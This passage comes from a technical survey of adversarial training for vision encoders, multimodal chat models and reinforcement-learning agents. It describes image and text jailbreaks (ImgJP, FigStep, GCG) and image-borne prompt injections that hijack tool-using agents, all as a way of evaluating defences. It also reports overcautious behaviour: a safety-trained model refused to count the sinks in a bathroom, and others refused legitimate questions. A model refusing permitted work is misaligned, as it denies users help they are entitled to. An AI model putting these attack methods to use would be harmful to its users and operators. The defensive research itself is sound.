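Two passes through ImageNet give an encoder little opportunity to learn new features, and FARE is designed to preserve the existing ones. AdvXL, which Wang and colleagues used to reach 71.0% robust accuracy on ImageNet, instead trains a new encoder on adversarially altered web images. CLIP's text encoder supplies the training targets, and the new encoder is then fine-tuned adversarially on ImageNet. To limit computation, most of the training uses images only 84 pixels wide, followed by much shorter stages at 224 and 336 pixels.

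In *Double Visual Defense*, Wang, Xie and colleagues (2025) trained an image encoder adversarially with CLIP's loss. The search changes each picture so that it matches the wrong captions in its batch, and the update trains the encoder to match the altered picture to the right caption. They trained the encoder, ΔCLIP, on about 5.1 billion samples at 112 pixels with two search steps, then 512 million at 224 pixels with three steps and 128 million at 336 pixels with four. The perturbation radius rose from 4/255 to 8/255 in the last stage. Training took about a week on a large cluster of Google TPUs.

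ΔCLIP reached 60.0% accuracy on ImageNet under attack at 4/255, compared with 42.5% for TeCoA and 35.4% for FARE. Its clean accuracy was 74.8%, close to the 76.6% of OpenAI's CLIP at the same resolution. Its lead under attack was widest on car models, where it kept 88.0% accuracy and FARE kept 12.7%. It did poorly on EuroSAT, a set of satellite images, with 37.8% clean accuracy, compared with CLIP's 61.4%, and only 5.0% under attack. ΔCLIP is a larger network than the TeCoA and FARE encoders, takes larger images and was trained on different captions, so adversarial pretraining may not account for all of the improvement.

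A new encoder like this can't simply replace CLIP in an existing model, because the connector was trained on CLIP's vectors. *Robust-LLaVA* (Malik, Shamshad and colleagues, 2025) put AdvXL's encoders into LLaVA and retrained the connector and language model. Under attack at 4/255, the largest encoder gave a COCO captioning score of 76.6, compared with 35.1 for FARE. On clean images it scored 110.4, below FARE's 117.3.

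Retraining LLaVA for every candidate encoder would take a lot of compute, so the researchers also developed a quick test. It fits a linear map W that brings the new encoder's vectors as close as possible to CLIP's, then uses CLIP's text encoder to classify images under attack. If a linear map can align the encoder's vectors with those of matching captions, a connector can probably learn to use the encoder too. AdvXL's encoders did well on this test, and smaller encoders trained adversarially only on ImageNet did worse.

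Malik, Naseer and Khan (2026), in *Investigating Adversarial Robustness of Multi-modal Large Language Models*, extended the comparison to encoders that had AdvXL's web pretraining but not its ImageNet stage. The table gives results for LLaVA with five encoders. The attacks use a radius of 8/255 and several correct answers as targets. Caption scores are averages over two datasets and question scores over four. The last column is for TextVQA, where the model has to read text in the image.

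| Encoder | Adversarial training | Captions, clean | Captions, attacked | Questions, attacked | TextVQA, clean |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| CLIP-L | None | 100.3 | 1.1 | 0% | 42.9% |
| FARE-L | ImageNet, kept close to CLIP | 87.6 | 13.0 | 14.2% | 31.0% |
| ViT-B/16 | ImageNet only | 54.3 | 7.3 | 10.1% | 9.8% |
| AdvXL-G | Web captions, then ImageNet | 85.7 | 34.4 | 22.4% | 22.6% |
| AdvXLCLIP-L | Web captions only | 96.1 | 41.6 | 25.9% | 39.0% |

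AdvXLCLIP-L is the same size as the CLIP and FARE encoders, so its lead over FARE doesn't come from a bigger network. It also beat AdvXL-G, which has about three times as many parameters. The ImageNet stage probably explains AdvXL-G's weaker result, since training an encoder only to sort pictures into object classes does little to preserve information about any writing in them.

Malik, Naseer and Khan conclude that training on captions matters more than scale. The ViT-B/16 comparison can't establish this, because that encoder was trained without captions and on far less data, and is also smaller. Separating the effect of captions from that of scale would require an encoder adversarially trained on a web-scale set of images with class labels instead of captions.

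Their results also show that a weak attack can make a model look much more robust than it is. An 8/255 attack with a single correct answer as its target left undefended LLaVA with 26.3% accuracy on VQAv2. Accuracy fell to zero when the attack used several correct answers and was repeated more precisely on the images where it had first failed.

### Adversarial training after the language model is attached

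Once the parts are connected, developers can also run adversarial training on the whole model. The search changes the picture to make the correct reply less likely, and the update makes that reply more likely despite the change:

min over θ of E[ max over δ of −log p(y | x + δ, u) ]

where u is the user's question and y is the correct reply. *Double Visual Defense* tested this on LLaVA with ΔCLIP. Each cell in the table gives the clean score and then the scores at 4/255 and 8/255.

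| Encoder | Adversarial training of the whole model | COCO captions (CIDEr) | VQAv2 accuracy (%) |
|---|---|---|---|
| CLIP | No | 121.7 / 4.4 / 2.6 | 71.5 / 0.3 / 0.0 |
| FARE | No | 106.8 / 52.8 / 30.4 | 66.4 / 30.5 / 20.7 |
| ΔCLIP | No | 120.1 / 100.1 / 76.4 | 74.8 / 59.6 / 41.1 |
| ΔCLIP | At 4/255 | 116.6 / 104.4 / 79.8 | 73.8 / 64.9 / 43.9 |
| ΔCLIP | At 8/255 | 108.6 / 95.4 / 81.3 | 69.5 / 61.0 / 52.4 |

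Most of the robustness came from the encoder. Training the whole model raised VQAv2 scores at 8/255 by up to 11 points, but reduced clean performance. The scores aren't directly comparable with those in *Robust-LLaVA*, where FARE scored only 18.0 on COCO at 8/255, because the teams attacked different images, possibly with attacks of different strength.

This training fails if the encoder isn't already robust. When Wang, Xie and colleagues tried it on LLaVA with ordinary CLIP, the model collapsed. Malik, Naseer and Khan got the same result. The average captioning score on clean pictures fell from 100.3 to 54.8, and performance under their strongest attack was zero. This may be because an attack on ordinary CLIP destroys so much information that the language model does best by ignoring the picture. Mądry and colleagues' smallest networks failed in a similar way, giving the same answer for every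 image.

With AdvXLCLIP-L as the encoder, training the whole model raised average question accuracy under the strongest attack from 25.9% to 30.2%. At this stage, *Double Visual Defense* kept training the encoder at a twentieth of the normal learning rate, while Malik, Naseer and Khan got better results by freezing it, since updating it lowered the captioning score under attack from 43.5 to 35.1. Neither paper compares learning rates, so a low enough one might avoid this drop.

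Malik, Naseer and Khan also measured how far the attacks moved the vectors that reach the language model. The vectors for an attacked picture and its clean original had a cosine similarity of 0.53 with ordinary CLIP and about 0.95 with their adversarially trained model. Adding random noise to the attacked picture raised CLIP's figure to 0.71 and restored much of the lost performance without retraining. The noise still helped against attackers who averaged their gradients over many noisy copies, but Malik, Naseer and Khan say it doesn't stop a fully adaptive attacker.

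### The text encoder

TeCoA, FARE and ΔCLIP leave CLIP's text encoder undefended. LLaVA doesn't use that encoder, but zero-shot classifiers do, and an attacker who can change a caption can move its embedding away from that of the matching image. *Robustness in Both Domains* (2025) trains the text encoder with a loss similar to the one used for images. This training requires searching over discrete changes to the text, as it does for text classifiers.

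VILLA, an earlier method published by Gan and colleagues in 2020, aimed to improve ordinary accuracy rather than robustness on tasks such as answering questions about pictures. It perturbed either the vectors for image regions or the word embeddings, during both pretraining and fine-tuning. Accuracy improved, but as with FreeLB, the gains are not evidence that the model resists attacks.

### Larger changes and readable text

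A larger radius weakens the protection. *Double Visual Defense* repeated the attack with chosen messages at 16/255, with 60 attempts per model. The attack succeeded 65.0% of the time against FARE, 26.7% against TeCoA and 3.3% against ΔCLIP with the whole model trained at 8/255. TeCoA's result overstates its protection, because the test counts any reply without the exact message as a success for the defence, and LLaVA's captions with TeCoA often had little to do with the picture.

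Robust encoders can also be worse than ordinary CLIP at coping with everyday changes to images. *Robust-LLaVA* measured how much captioning scores fell as weather effects and other distortions went from mild to severe. For fog, the drop was 14% with CLIP, 84% with FARE and 57% with AdvXL's largest encoder; for contrast changes, it was 31%, 94% and 96% respectively. The AdvXL encoder did better than CLIP on random noise and JPEG compression, which make many small changes to pixels, much like the perturbations used in training.

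Some vision-language models use several encoders to capture more detail, so an attacker can choose which one to target. When Malik, Shamshad and colleagues combined AdvXL's largest encoder with ordinary CLIP, the COCO score on clean images rose from 110.4 to 125.9. The score under attack at 4/255 fell from 93.2 to 18.1, because the attacker could target CLIP.

An attacker can also write words in the picture. *Double Visual Defense* reports that parts of the attacker's chosen message seemed to appear in pictures altered by the 16/255 attack on its fully trained models. Apparently, the most effective way to make these models write a message was to put it in the picture. An encoder can't be expected to block this, because the words are really in the picture, and an encoder that ignored them would be useless for reading a receipt or a road sign. The language model has to decide whether to follow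 them, as it does with instructions in an email or on a web page.

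## Chat models that take both images and text

A robust image encoder keeps altered pixels from changing what a picture appears to show, but the language model must still refuse harmful requests. Developers often train the language model to refuse such requests in text and attach the image encoder separately, so an attacker can use images to bypass the text training. The attacker can also use gradients to optimize the pixels, which is much easier than searching over tokens.

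Researchers knew about this weakness before anyone trained models to resist it. In 2023, Carlini and colleagues found that altered images could make chat models produce toxic text, while the text attacks available then mostly failed. The same year, Qi and colleagues found that a single altered image could get a model to comply with many different harmful requests.

Adding harmful pictures to ordinary safety training helps only against some attacks. VLGuard, a method of this kind, fine-tunes a model on toxic pictures and questions paired with safe replies, without searching for attacks. Yin, Cao and colleagues (2025), in *Towards Robust Multimodal Large Language Models Against Jailbreak Attacks*, tested it on two sizes of LLaVA-1.5. VLGuard reduced the average success rate of FigStep, which prints a harmful question on a white picture and asks the model in harmless words to answer it, from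 43% to 1%. It was much less effective against ImgJP, which optimizes the pixels so that the model starts its reply by agreeing. ImgJP's average success rate fell only from 67% to 62%, and on the smaller model it rose from 75% to 88%.

### SafeMLLM: sixteen vectors instead of a picture

Yin and colleagues' own method, SafeMLLM, searches for damaging inputs during training, but it doesn't alter any pixels. It places eight free vectors before the harmful request, where the picture would normally go, and eight after it, where an attacker would put a suffix. The vectors start as the embeddings of random words. Forty gradient steps then change them to minimize

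−log p(c | A, x, B) − λ · log σ( log p(c | A, x, B) − log p(r | A, x, B) )

Here x is the request, A and B are the two groups of vectors, c is an opening that agrees to help, r is a refusal, and σ is the logistic function from the DPO loss. The first term makes agreement more likely, and the second, with λ = 0.1, favors agreement over refusal. Yin and colleagues avoided only lowering the probability of the refusal, because that can make the model write nonsense. The search is for a general jailbreak, since one set of vectors has to work on four requests at once.

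The update keeps the vectors fixed and swaps c and r in the formula. It also adds the ordinary loss on four harmless questions about pictures, giving both parts equal weight. It trains a small set of weights added to the connector and the language model, and leaves the image encoder unchanged. Training on 100 harmful questions and 500 harmless picture questions took about four hours on one A100.

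The team also tried perturbing a real image in place of the first eight vectors. LLaVA turns each image into 576 vectors, so every search step has far more to process. On the 13-billion-parameter LLaVA, a training iteration took 264 seconds with an image and 39 seconds with the eight vectors. ImgJP never succeeded against that model after either kind of training. On the smaller LLaVA, it succeeded 5% of the time after training with an image and 6% after training with the eight vectors.

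The table gives average attack success rates over six models, two sizes each of MiniGPT-4, InstructBLIP and LLaVA. For comparison, Yin and colleagues trained only the language models with R2D2 or CAT, then reattached the image encoders. VAA, an attack by Qi and colleagues, optimizes an image to make the model write toxic text. MM-SafetyBench puts harmful keywords in a generated picture.

| Attack | What it changes | No defence | R2D2 | CAT | SafeMLLM |
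|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| ImgJP | Pixels | 64.0% | 32.0% | 19.8% | 1.5% |
| VAA | Pixels | 35.8% | 12.0% | 4.6% | 0.4% |
| GCG | Text | 59.0% | 23.2% | 9.7% | 0.0% |
| AutoDAN | Text | 81.2% | 41.3% | 26.0% | 0.2% |
| FigStep | Writing in the picture | 35.0% | 26.0% | 18.7% | 0.0% |
| MM-SafetyBench | Picture and keywords | 16.5% | 11.4% | 7.9% | 0.1% |

Yin and colleagues ran ImgJP for only 100 steps, optimizing a single image on 25 requests and then testing it on 100 others. Schlarmann and colleagues needed up to 10,000 steps to expose weak encoders. An attacker who ran a longer search for each request could probably do better than 1.5%. VAA also failed after 5,000 steps, which is reassuring, but it too used one image for every request. Neither test limited how far the pixels could change, so a small ε didn't hold back the attacks.

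The position of the vectors matters. When the team left out the eight vectors before the request, ImgJP's success rate on the larger InstructBLIP rose from 0% to 23%, while leaving out the eight after the request raised it only to 1%. Howe and colleagues' text classifiers had a similar weakness, since training on suffixes gave little protection against strings placed at the start.

The loss on ordinary picture questions was essential for two of the three larger models. Without it, GPT-4's rating of the model's answers fell from 6.8 to 2.1 out of ten for the larger MiniGPT-4 and from 7.3 to 2.0 for InstructBLIP, but hardly changed for LLaVA. One model trained without this loss refused to count the sinks in a bathroom, saying it couldn't encourage "unsafe behavior".

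With that loss included, overall scores on MM-Vet, a set of 217 questions about pictures, rose slightly for five of the six models. The smaller LLaVA, for example, went from 32.2 to 32.5. The exception was the smaller InstructBLIP, which fell from 29.8 to 29.1. Scores for recognizing text in pictures fell from 22.6 to 13.5 for the smaller InstructBLIP and from 14.2 to 9.3 for the larger MiniGPT-4, but didn't fall for LLaVA. MM-Vet tests general ability, so it wouldn't show whether a model now refuses harmless questions that sound dangerous.

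### ProEAT: altered pixels and suffixes together

Lu, Pang and colleagues (2025), in *Adversarial Training for Multimodal Large Language Models against Jailbreak Attacks*, attack both kinds of input directly. Their method, ProEAT, began with the connector alone. If g is the connector's output for a picture, PGD looks for the pixel change that most increases

‖ g(x + δ) − g(x) ‖²

and the update reduces it. This resembles FARE's loss, moved from the encoder to the connector. But FARE compares the new vector with one from a frozen copy, whereas both terms here appear to come from the network in training. A connector that gave the same output for every picture would have a loss of zero and be useless, so something else has to preserve the picture's content.

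ProEAT pairs each of 520 harmful questions with an ImageNet photograph. It alters the pixels by up to 8/255 and adds a suffix found by 20 GCG steps, both chosen to draw out a harmful reply. It then trains the connector and the language model to refuse despite the two attacks. The full version adds a loss on ordinary conversations so that the model answers ordinary questions as before.

ProEAT adjusts the balance between the two losses during training. It keeps a moving average m of each and sets

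weight of the adversarial loss = m_adv / (m_adv + m_clean)

with the remaining weight on the clean loss. If the averages are 3 and 1, the adversarial loss gets 75% of the weight. Training therefore concentrates on whichever task the model currently does worse, within fixed limits. On a small model called Bunny, removing this adjustment changed the results only modestly. Accuracy on ordinary questions was 52.3% without it and 54.7% with it in a comparable run, and average attack success was 6% and 7%.

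A further term compares both losses with a reference model's, supposedly to keep the new model's behaviour close to the reference. As the formula is written, the term can't do much, because the reference model's losses don't depend on the parameters being trained and so drop out of the gradient. If the two balancing weights are treated as constants, the term only makes each gradient step larger.

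The main tests used five attacks from existing collections: three groups of text jailbreaks, FigStep, and pictures related to a harmful request. The attacks' average success rate fell from 45.2% to 5.4% on LLaVA and from 43.4% to 6.8% on mPLUG-Owl2, a model with 8.2 billion parameters. Accuracy on LLaVA-Bench, a set of ordinary questions about pictures, rose from 54.5% to 57.7% for LLaVA and fell from 65.0% to 61.5% for mPLUG-Owl2.

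Bunny's headline results seem the best of all, with attack success falling from 26.6% to 0.2% and accuracy from 55.4% to 54.7%, but the two final figures appear to come from different points in training. After one pass through the data, Bunny had 54.7% accuracy and an average attack success rate of 5.6%. The 0.2% matches the second and third passes, when accuracy was 52.7% and then 51.3%. The defence still works well, but it reduces accuracy more than the headline figures suggest.

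The results for LLaVA are also inconsistent. Three of Lu and colleagues' comparisons include what appears to be the same LLaVA model, with 57.7% accuracy. FigStep's success rates against it in the three comparisons are 18%, 7% and 4%, and the rates for the related pictures are 0%, 27% and 16%. The two comparisons that include all five attacks have similar average success rates, 5.4% and 7%, so the large overall improvement is probably real. The results for individual attacks vary too much to support fine distinctions.

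None of the five attacks uses gradients to change pixels, even though the training does. Lu and colleagues tested this kind of attack separately with BAP, which attacks the picture and text together. They also tested GCG, the text search used in training. Over 100 attempts each, BAP's success rate on LLaVA fell from 68% to 2%, and GCG's from 98% to 8%. They describe both as adaptive attacks by someone who knows the defence, but the BAP result is more informative because the model was already trained against GCG.

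The refusals used in training mattered as much as the search. When LLaVA was trained on one fixed refusal, the FigStep attack never succeeded, but accuracy on ordinary questions was only 50.5%, and the model sometimes refused legitimate questions. With varied refusals written by GPT-4, accuracy was 57.7%, but FigStep succeeded 18% of the time. SafeMLLM also trains on varied refusals from GPT-4.

### Training without refusals

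A model can become harder to jailbreak with altered images without any training on harmful requests, as Malik and colleagues found with their robust versions of LLaVA. In the adversarially trained version, they train the connector and language model to answer ordinary questions correctly despite pixel changes of up to 4/255. This training uses only one loss, so there is no need to balance safety against usefulness. At every attack strength they tried, their robust models produced substantially less toxic text when an attacker paired an altered image with a harmful prompt.

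An attack through pixels depends on changing the vectors that reach the language model, and this training makes those vectors hard to change. Adding adversarial training to a model that already had the robust encoder moderately reduced average accuracy on questions about clean pictures, from 51.9% to 49.4%. But the training doesn't teach the model to refuse harmful requests written in plain text or printed legibly in a picture, so for those the model relies on whatever safety training it already had.

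### Text training against image attacks

Developers have far more safety data for text than for images, so they would save a lot of work if training on text also protected against image attacks. The R2D2 and CAT results above are direct evidence that it partly does. Neither method used images, yet R2D2 halved ImgJP's average success rate and CAT reduced it by more than two thirds. These results fit the informal explanation of why CAT helps against token attacks, which is that all jailbreaks have to shift the same later layers.

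Whether CAT or R2D2 protected better against image attacks depended on the model. On LLaVA, ImgJP succeeded 6.5% of the time after CAT and 44% after R2D2. CAT might be expected to transfer better because it perturbs vectors, which are continuous like pixels, while R2D2 swaps tokens. But on both sizes of MiniGPT-4, ImgJP succeeded more often after CAT than after R2D2, and after CAT it still broke the larger one on half of the requests. Text training is a useful start, but Yin and colleagues got much lower attack success rates by also putting perturbations in the image's place in the input.

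Chakraborty and colleagues reached a similar conclusion in 2024 using unlearning, which trains a model to stop producing certain content. They applied it only to text and found that jailbreaks involving images also became less successful. The language model produces the harmful reply whether the jailbreak uses text alone or includes images. However, unlearning doesn't search for inputs that make the current model fail, so this is evidence about how safety training transfers in general, not about adversarial training.

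Training against image attacks may also protect a model against text attacks. Lu and colleagues trained Bunny for one pass with each kind of attack. The table shows its accuracy on ordinary questions and the success rates of the five attacks.

| Attacks in training | Accuracy | Logic | Persuasion | Templates | FigStep | Related pictures |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| No adversarial training | 55.4% | 23% | 7% | 46% | 42% | 15% |
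| Suffixes only | 49.6% | 40% | 23% | 45% | 14% | 14% |
| Pixels only | 51.3% | 0% | 15% | 7% | 14% | 0% |
| Both | 54.7% | 0% | 8% | 2% | 23% | 2% |

Training on altered pixels worked much better against text templates than training on text suffixes, which didn't help. One explanation is that ten GCG steps are too few to find a strong suffix, while ten gradient steps on pixels are enough to find a strong image. The model trained on pixels would then have learned to refuse under strong attacks. The last run used 20 pixel steps, so its advantage doesn't come only from combining the attacks.

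The numbers are rough, since the persuasion rates for the trained models are all close to multiples of 1/13, which suggests that the test had very few prompts. The drop from 46% to 7% on templates is large enough to take seriously, but the differences of a few points are not.

### Injections written in a picture

Defensive training on text transferred most completely to images in SecPO, the defence against prompt injection. Chen and colleagues tested their Qwen3.6 27B models with Repeat-After-Me, an adaptive attack that writes an instruction on an image and keeps revising it. The attacker had 1,600 attempts at each of three goals: getting the model to reveal private information from its system prompt, getting it to call a harmful tool in a simulation, and getting a working agent called OpenClaw to call one. None of the models had defensive training on images.

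| | No defence | Meta-SecAlign | SecPO |
|---|---|---|---|
| Revealing private information | 100% | 100% | 0% |
| Calling a harmful tool | 96% | 77% | 0% |
| Hijacking OpenClaw | 80% | 92% | 0% |
| Accuracy on DocVQA | 96.0% | 95.8% | 95.2% |

DocVQA tests whether the model can still read by asking questions about scanned documents. SecPO lowered the model's DocVQA score by less than one point, which rules out the simplest unfavorable explanation, that the model had stopped reading text in images.

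Meta-SecAlign was also trained only on text injections, and it gave almost no protection here. It had also failed against adaptive text attacks, most of which SecPO withstood. How well a defense transfers to images seems to depend on how well the model learned to ignore injected text. Once the model has recognized the words in a picture, it probably represents them much like words in an email, so a model that has learned to reliably ignore instructions in text data would also ignore them in images.

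That explanation depends on the attack using readable words. An image with imperceptible pixel changes contains no instruction to recognize, and Repeat-After-Me doesn't test such images, so the 0% doesn't measure how well the same model would resist an attacker who optimized pixels using gradients. Running ImgJP's type of search on the SecPO model, with a harmful tool call as the target reply, would test this directly.

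### Models that control robots

A vision-language-action model takes camera images and an instruction and produces robot movements. None of the four studies in this section reports attack success rates for adversarial training on such a model. The closest is the ProEAT study, in which Lu and colleagues also tried their trained chat model with a robot arm, using toy grenades as props, and compared it with the original model in several scenarios. They say these trials confirm that the trained model is safe and accurate in physical use, but the attack success rates they report for ProEAT come from chat tests.

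Good results in chat may not carry over to robots. A refusal is a safe reply to someone asking for help with a weapon, and both SafeMLLM and ProEAT train for it. But if someone alters what a robot's camera sees while its owner asks for a cup, the robot should still fetch the cup, and stopping halfway could cause an accident. Malik and colleagues' loss would suit this case better because it trains for the correct output despite the altered picture. However, it treats each picture separately, while a robot's wrong movement changes the next picture its camera takes.

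## Control agents under disturbed forces and disturbed observations

Reinforcement learning trains programs by trial and error for problems like the robot's, in which each action affects what comes next. At each step the program, called the agent, observes the state of its surroundings, chooses an action and receives a number, the reward. A walking robot might earn reward for every bit of forward movement. The agent chooses actions by its policy π, usually a neural network that turns an observation into a probability for each action. Training looks for the policy with the highest expected return

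J(π) = E[ Σₜ γᵗ · rₜ ]

where rₜ is the reward at step t and γ, a number slightly below 1, makes later rewards count for less. Most of the experiments in this section use proximal policy optimization (PPO). It makes an action more likely if it led to a better return than expected and less likely if it led to a worse one, and it limits how far the policy can move in one update.

### Errors that compound

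A control agent learns only from rewards, which may arrive long after the actions that produced them, and is not given the correct action at each step. An attack that changes the agent's action may therefore do no harm, so the inner search must find disturbances that lower the return, perhaps many steps later.

Suppose an agent needs 20 steps to cross a narrow bridge, and an attack has a 5% chance of ruining each step and sending the agent over the edge. The agent gets across with probability 0.95²⁰, or about 36%. A classifier fooled on 5% of pictures would still get 95% right. On open ground, the attack would only slow the same agent down slightly.

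*Reward-Preserving Attacks For Robust Reinforcement Learning* (Schott, Gherbi and colleagues, 2026) uses a bridge of this kind to explain why one attack strength rarely suits a whole task. An attacker can hide almost everything from the agent on open ground without lasting harm, but the same attack on the bridge makes crossing impossible however long the agent trains. The agent then never receives the reward it would need to learn from.

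### RARL: a second agent that applies forces

Robust adversarial reinforcement learning (RARL), which Pinto and colleagues published in 2017, disturbs the robot's body. A simulator never matches a real robot exactly, and an error in its mass or friction affects the motion much as an extra force would. Pinto and colleagues therefore trained a second agent to push the simulated robot at chosen points, such as its feet. The two agents share one objective, which the robot maximizes and the adversary minimizes:

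max over π min over ν of E[ Σₜ γᵗ · r(sₜ, aₜ, bₜ) ]

Here π is the robot's policy, ν is the adversary's, sₜ is the state, aₜ is the robot's action and bₜ is the force. The game is zero-sum because the adversary's reward is −r. The robot learns for a while against a fixed adversary, then the adversary learns against the fixed robot, and the cycle repeats.

RARL's adversary is a network that keeps what it has learned from one round to the next, whereas PGD starts a new search for every image. The adversary can also combine disturbances over time, for example by pushing a robot slightly off balance so that a later push topples it.

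Pinto and colleagues tested the method on five simulated tasks. Their policies coped better than ordinarily trained ones with changes to the robot's mass or the friction of the ground. The researchers report better performance even without an adversary. The mass and friction tests are more informative because the adversary altered neither property during training.

Alternating training may not converge. In an invented game, for example, the agent picks a number x, the adversary picks y, and the agent's reward is x · y. At x = y = 0, neither can gain by moving alone. But if they start from x = 1 and y = 0 and take turns making gradient steps of size 0.5, x goes through 1, 0.75, 0.31, −0.20 and −0.67, and the pair (x, y) keeps circling (0, 0) without reaching it.

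In 2020 Kaiqing Zhang, Hu and Başar studied RARL on linear systems with quadratic costs, a standard case in control theory that can be analysed exactly. They found that simple alternating updates could easily destabilize the system, and proposed other update schemes that they could analyse. Schott and colleagues write that an adversary that chooses its worst disturbance at every step can also make training unstable or uninformative, by driving the robot into situations it can't escape. Several later methods restrain the adversary by penalizing large forces, weakening the attacks when training becomes unstable, or limiting how quickly the disturbance can change.

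### Disturbed observations

An attacker can also leave the robot's body alone and change what it observes. In 2020 Huan Zhang and colleagues defined the state-adversarial Markov decision process for this case. A Markov decision process is the usual mathematical model of reinforcement learning, in which the next state depends only on the current state and action. In the adversarial version, a function ν replaces each true state s with a false one, ν(s), from an allowed set B(s). This set usually contains every observation that differs from s by at most ε in each number. The agent acts on the false state, but the world continues from the true one:

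a ~ π( · | ν(s) ), then s′ ~ P( · | s, a )

For a fixed policy, finding the best attack is an ordinary reinforcement learning problem, with false observations as the actions and −r as the reward. Finding the best policy is harder. An ordinary decision process with finitely many states and actions has a deterministic policy that is best from every starting state. Huan Zhang and colleagues proved that under attack there may be no policy that is best from every state, and that for some random policies, no deterministic policy does at least as well from every state.

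A task with two states shows both effects. The correct action is "left" in state A and "right" in state B, and the attacker can make either state look like the other.

| Policy | Success from A | Success from B |
|---|---|---|
| Left when it sees A, right when it sees B | 0% | 0% |
| Always left | 100% | 0% |
| Always right | 0% | 100% |
| Toss a coin | 50% | 50% |

The policy that would be perfect without an attacker always fails under attack. "Always left" is best from A and "always right" is best from B, but no policy achieves 100% from both. Choosing by coin flip succeeds 50% of the time from each state, and no deterministic policy achieves at least 50% from both.

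### A penalty on changed actions

Huan Zhang and colleagues also proved a bound that suggested a practical defence. The most return an optimal attacker can take away, starting from any state, is at most

α · max over s, s̃ of D_TV( π(·|s), π(·|s̃) )

where s̃ is an allowed false version of s, and α is a constant that doesn't depend on the policy. The total variation distance D_TV measures, on a scale from 0 to 1, how much the false observation changes the action probabilities. If no allowed false observation changes the policy's behaviour, the attacker can do nothing.

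The defence, often called SA-Reg, adds to PPO's loss the penalty

κ · Σₛ max over s̃ of KL( π(·|s) ‖ π(·|s̃) )

summed over the states in a training batch. KL is the Kullback–Leibler divergence, and κ sets the strength of the penalty. Shen and colleagues independently proposed a similar penalty the same year. It works like the second term of TRADES, and it needs no correct action because it only compares the policy with itself.

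Policies for robots usually output a mean and a spread for each motor. If an attack moves the mean from 0.5 to 0.8 and the spread is 0.3, the divergence is ½ · (0.3/0.3)² = 0.5. With a spread of 0.1, it would be 4.5. A policy can therefore reduce the penalty by acting more randomly, even if attacks still move its mean just as far, though random movements usually reduce reward.

The inner maximum can be bounded with interval bound propagation, as for text classifiers, or approximated by a gradient search with added noise. The search needs noise because it starts at s̃ = s, where the divergence and its gradient are both zero. Andam, Bentahar and Hedabou (2026), in *Robust Policy Optimization via Adversarial Importance Sampling*, report a bug in SA-Reg's original code that made this noise too small early in training, when the allowed disturbance is also small. As a result, the search could hardly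 leave its starting point. Later methods built on the same code and inherited the bug.

### Attackers that plan ahead

SA-Reg penalizes a changed action equally on open ground and on the bridge. In 2021, Huan Zhang and colleagues replaced the step-by-step search with an attacker that learns from whole episodes. Their method, alternating training with learned adversaries (ATLA), follows RARL's schedule, but the adversary outputs a false observation instead of a force. The agent then trains on the resulting episodes.

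The adversary has to choose a value for every number in the observation. HalfCheetah, a simulated two-legged runner, has 17 of these numbers but only six motors. In 2022 Sun and colleagues used this difference in PA-AD, a two-part attack. A learned "director" chooses a target action for the robot, and an FGSM-style gradient step searches for a false observation that produces that action. The learned part then chooses six numbers instead of 17, and the reduction is much larger for agents that observe images. Agents trained against PA-AD attackers are called PA-ATLA.

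Training a second agent roughly doubles the computation. WocaR-RL, which Liang and colleagues published in 2022, does without one. It trains an extra network Q to estimate the return that would remain if an attacker disturbed every later observation. The target for Q is

r + γ · min over â of Q(s′, â)

where the minimum covers only the actions that an allowed disturbance could make the policy take in the next state s′. For example, suppose three actions in that state have worst-case values of 10, 8 and 2, but no allowed disturbance can bring about the third. The target then uses 8. PPO favours actions with high worst-case values, and a version of the SA-Reg penalty counts most in states where a bad action would be most costly.

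### Advis: estimating attacked returns from recorded episodes

Andam and colleagues designed adversarial importance sampling (Advis) to plan for whole episodes without a second agent or an extra network. It reuses the episodes PPO has collected and computes how likely the policy would have been to take each recorded action under attack. The formula comes from an earlier method called Radial. Given bounds on how far an attack can move the policy's output, the formula assigns the lowest possible probability to actions that turned out well and the highest possible probability to actions that turned out badly.

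Advis then reweights each episode by the product

ρ = Πₜ π_wc(aₜ | sₜ) / π_old(aₜ | sₜ)

where π_wc gives the probabilities under attack and π_old gives those of the policy that collected the episode. Suppose two episodes had returns of 10 and 2, and an attack would make the first half as likely and the second one and a half times as likely. The average return was 6, and the estimate under attack is (0.5 · 10 + 1.5 · 2) / 2 = 4. One version of the loss penalizes this gap of 2. Another maximizes the attacked return directly.

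The weights are unstable because each is a product of many ratios. If an attack reduces the probability of each action from 0.5 to 0.4, the weight is about 0.11 after 10 steps and 2 × 10⁻¹⁰ after 100. Andam and colleagues therefore compute the weights over short windows, normalize them across episodes, and raise ε gradually until three quarters of the way through training.

Radial's formula also uses the most harmful shift for each recorded action separately, so the worst-case probabilities don't come from a single attack and needn't add up to one over all actions. The estimate is a useful training signal, but it doesn't measure the return under a real attacker.

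### Returns with and without attack

The table gives Andam and colleagues' results for six defences on three robots in the physics simulator MuJoCo. All six used PPO, the same small network and two million training steps. Each cell contains the return without attack and the lowest return under any of 2,328 learned attackers. The three kinds of attacker were ATLA's, PA-AD, and Robust SARSA, which learns to estimate the value of actions and then steers the agent towards low-value ones.

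| Defence | HalfCheetah, ε = 0.15 | Hopper, ε = 0.075 | Walker2d, ε = 0.05 |
|---|---|---|---|
| SA-Reg (2020) | 4,903 / 3,796 | 3,555 / 1,129 | 6,129 / 401 |
| Radial (2021) | 4,054 / 4,028 | 3,487 / 859 | 3,114 / 543 |
| ATLA (2021) | 5,401 / 343 | 3,261 / 869 | 6,132 / 222 |
| PA-ATLA (2022) | 4,294 / 1,934 | 3,106 / 615 | 5,781 / 1,624 |
| WocaR-RL (2022) | 5,666 / −89 | 3,317 / 596 | 6,403 / 185 |
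| Advis (2026) | 4,781 / 4,111 | 2,600 / 1,569 | 4,627 / 2,155 |

SA-Reg lost 23% of its return on HalfCheetah and 93% on Walker2d, although the disturbance on Walker2d was only a third as large. Compounding errors may explain much of the difference. An episode on Hopper or Walker2d ends when the robot falls, so the agent loses all later reward, whereas HalfCheetah can continue after a stumble.

Advis had the highest return under attack on all three robots, but its clean return was more than a quarter below the best on Hopper and Walker2d. Its lead is also less secure than it appears in the table. On Walker2d, returns varied by more than 1,000 points from episode to episode, and SA-Reg beat Advis when Andam and colleagues averaged over more than the worst 2% of attackers. They chose each method's settings after testing on the same attackers used in the results, and tried at least 135 settings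 for Advis but at most 72 for SA-Reg. With A3C, a different training algorithm, Advis led clearly on Walker2d but by only four points on Hopper.

The older methods may also look worse here than they should, because earlier work often combined them with SA-Reg, while Andam and colleagues tested each one alone. They also rewrote all of the code, and where the original program differed from its published description, they sometimes followed the description. For example, WocaR-RL's original code left out the extra weight on critical states. The table has no row for ordinary PPO, so it ranks the defences without showing how much each one helps.

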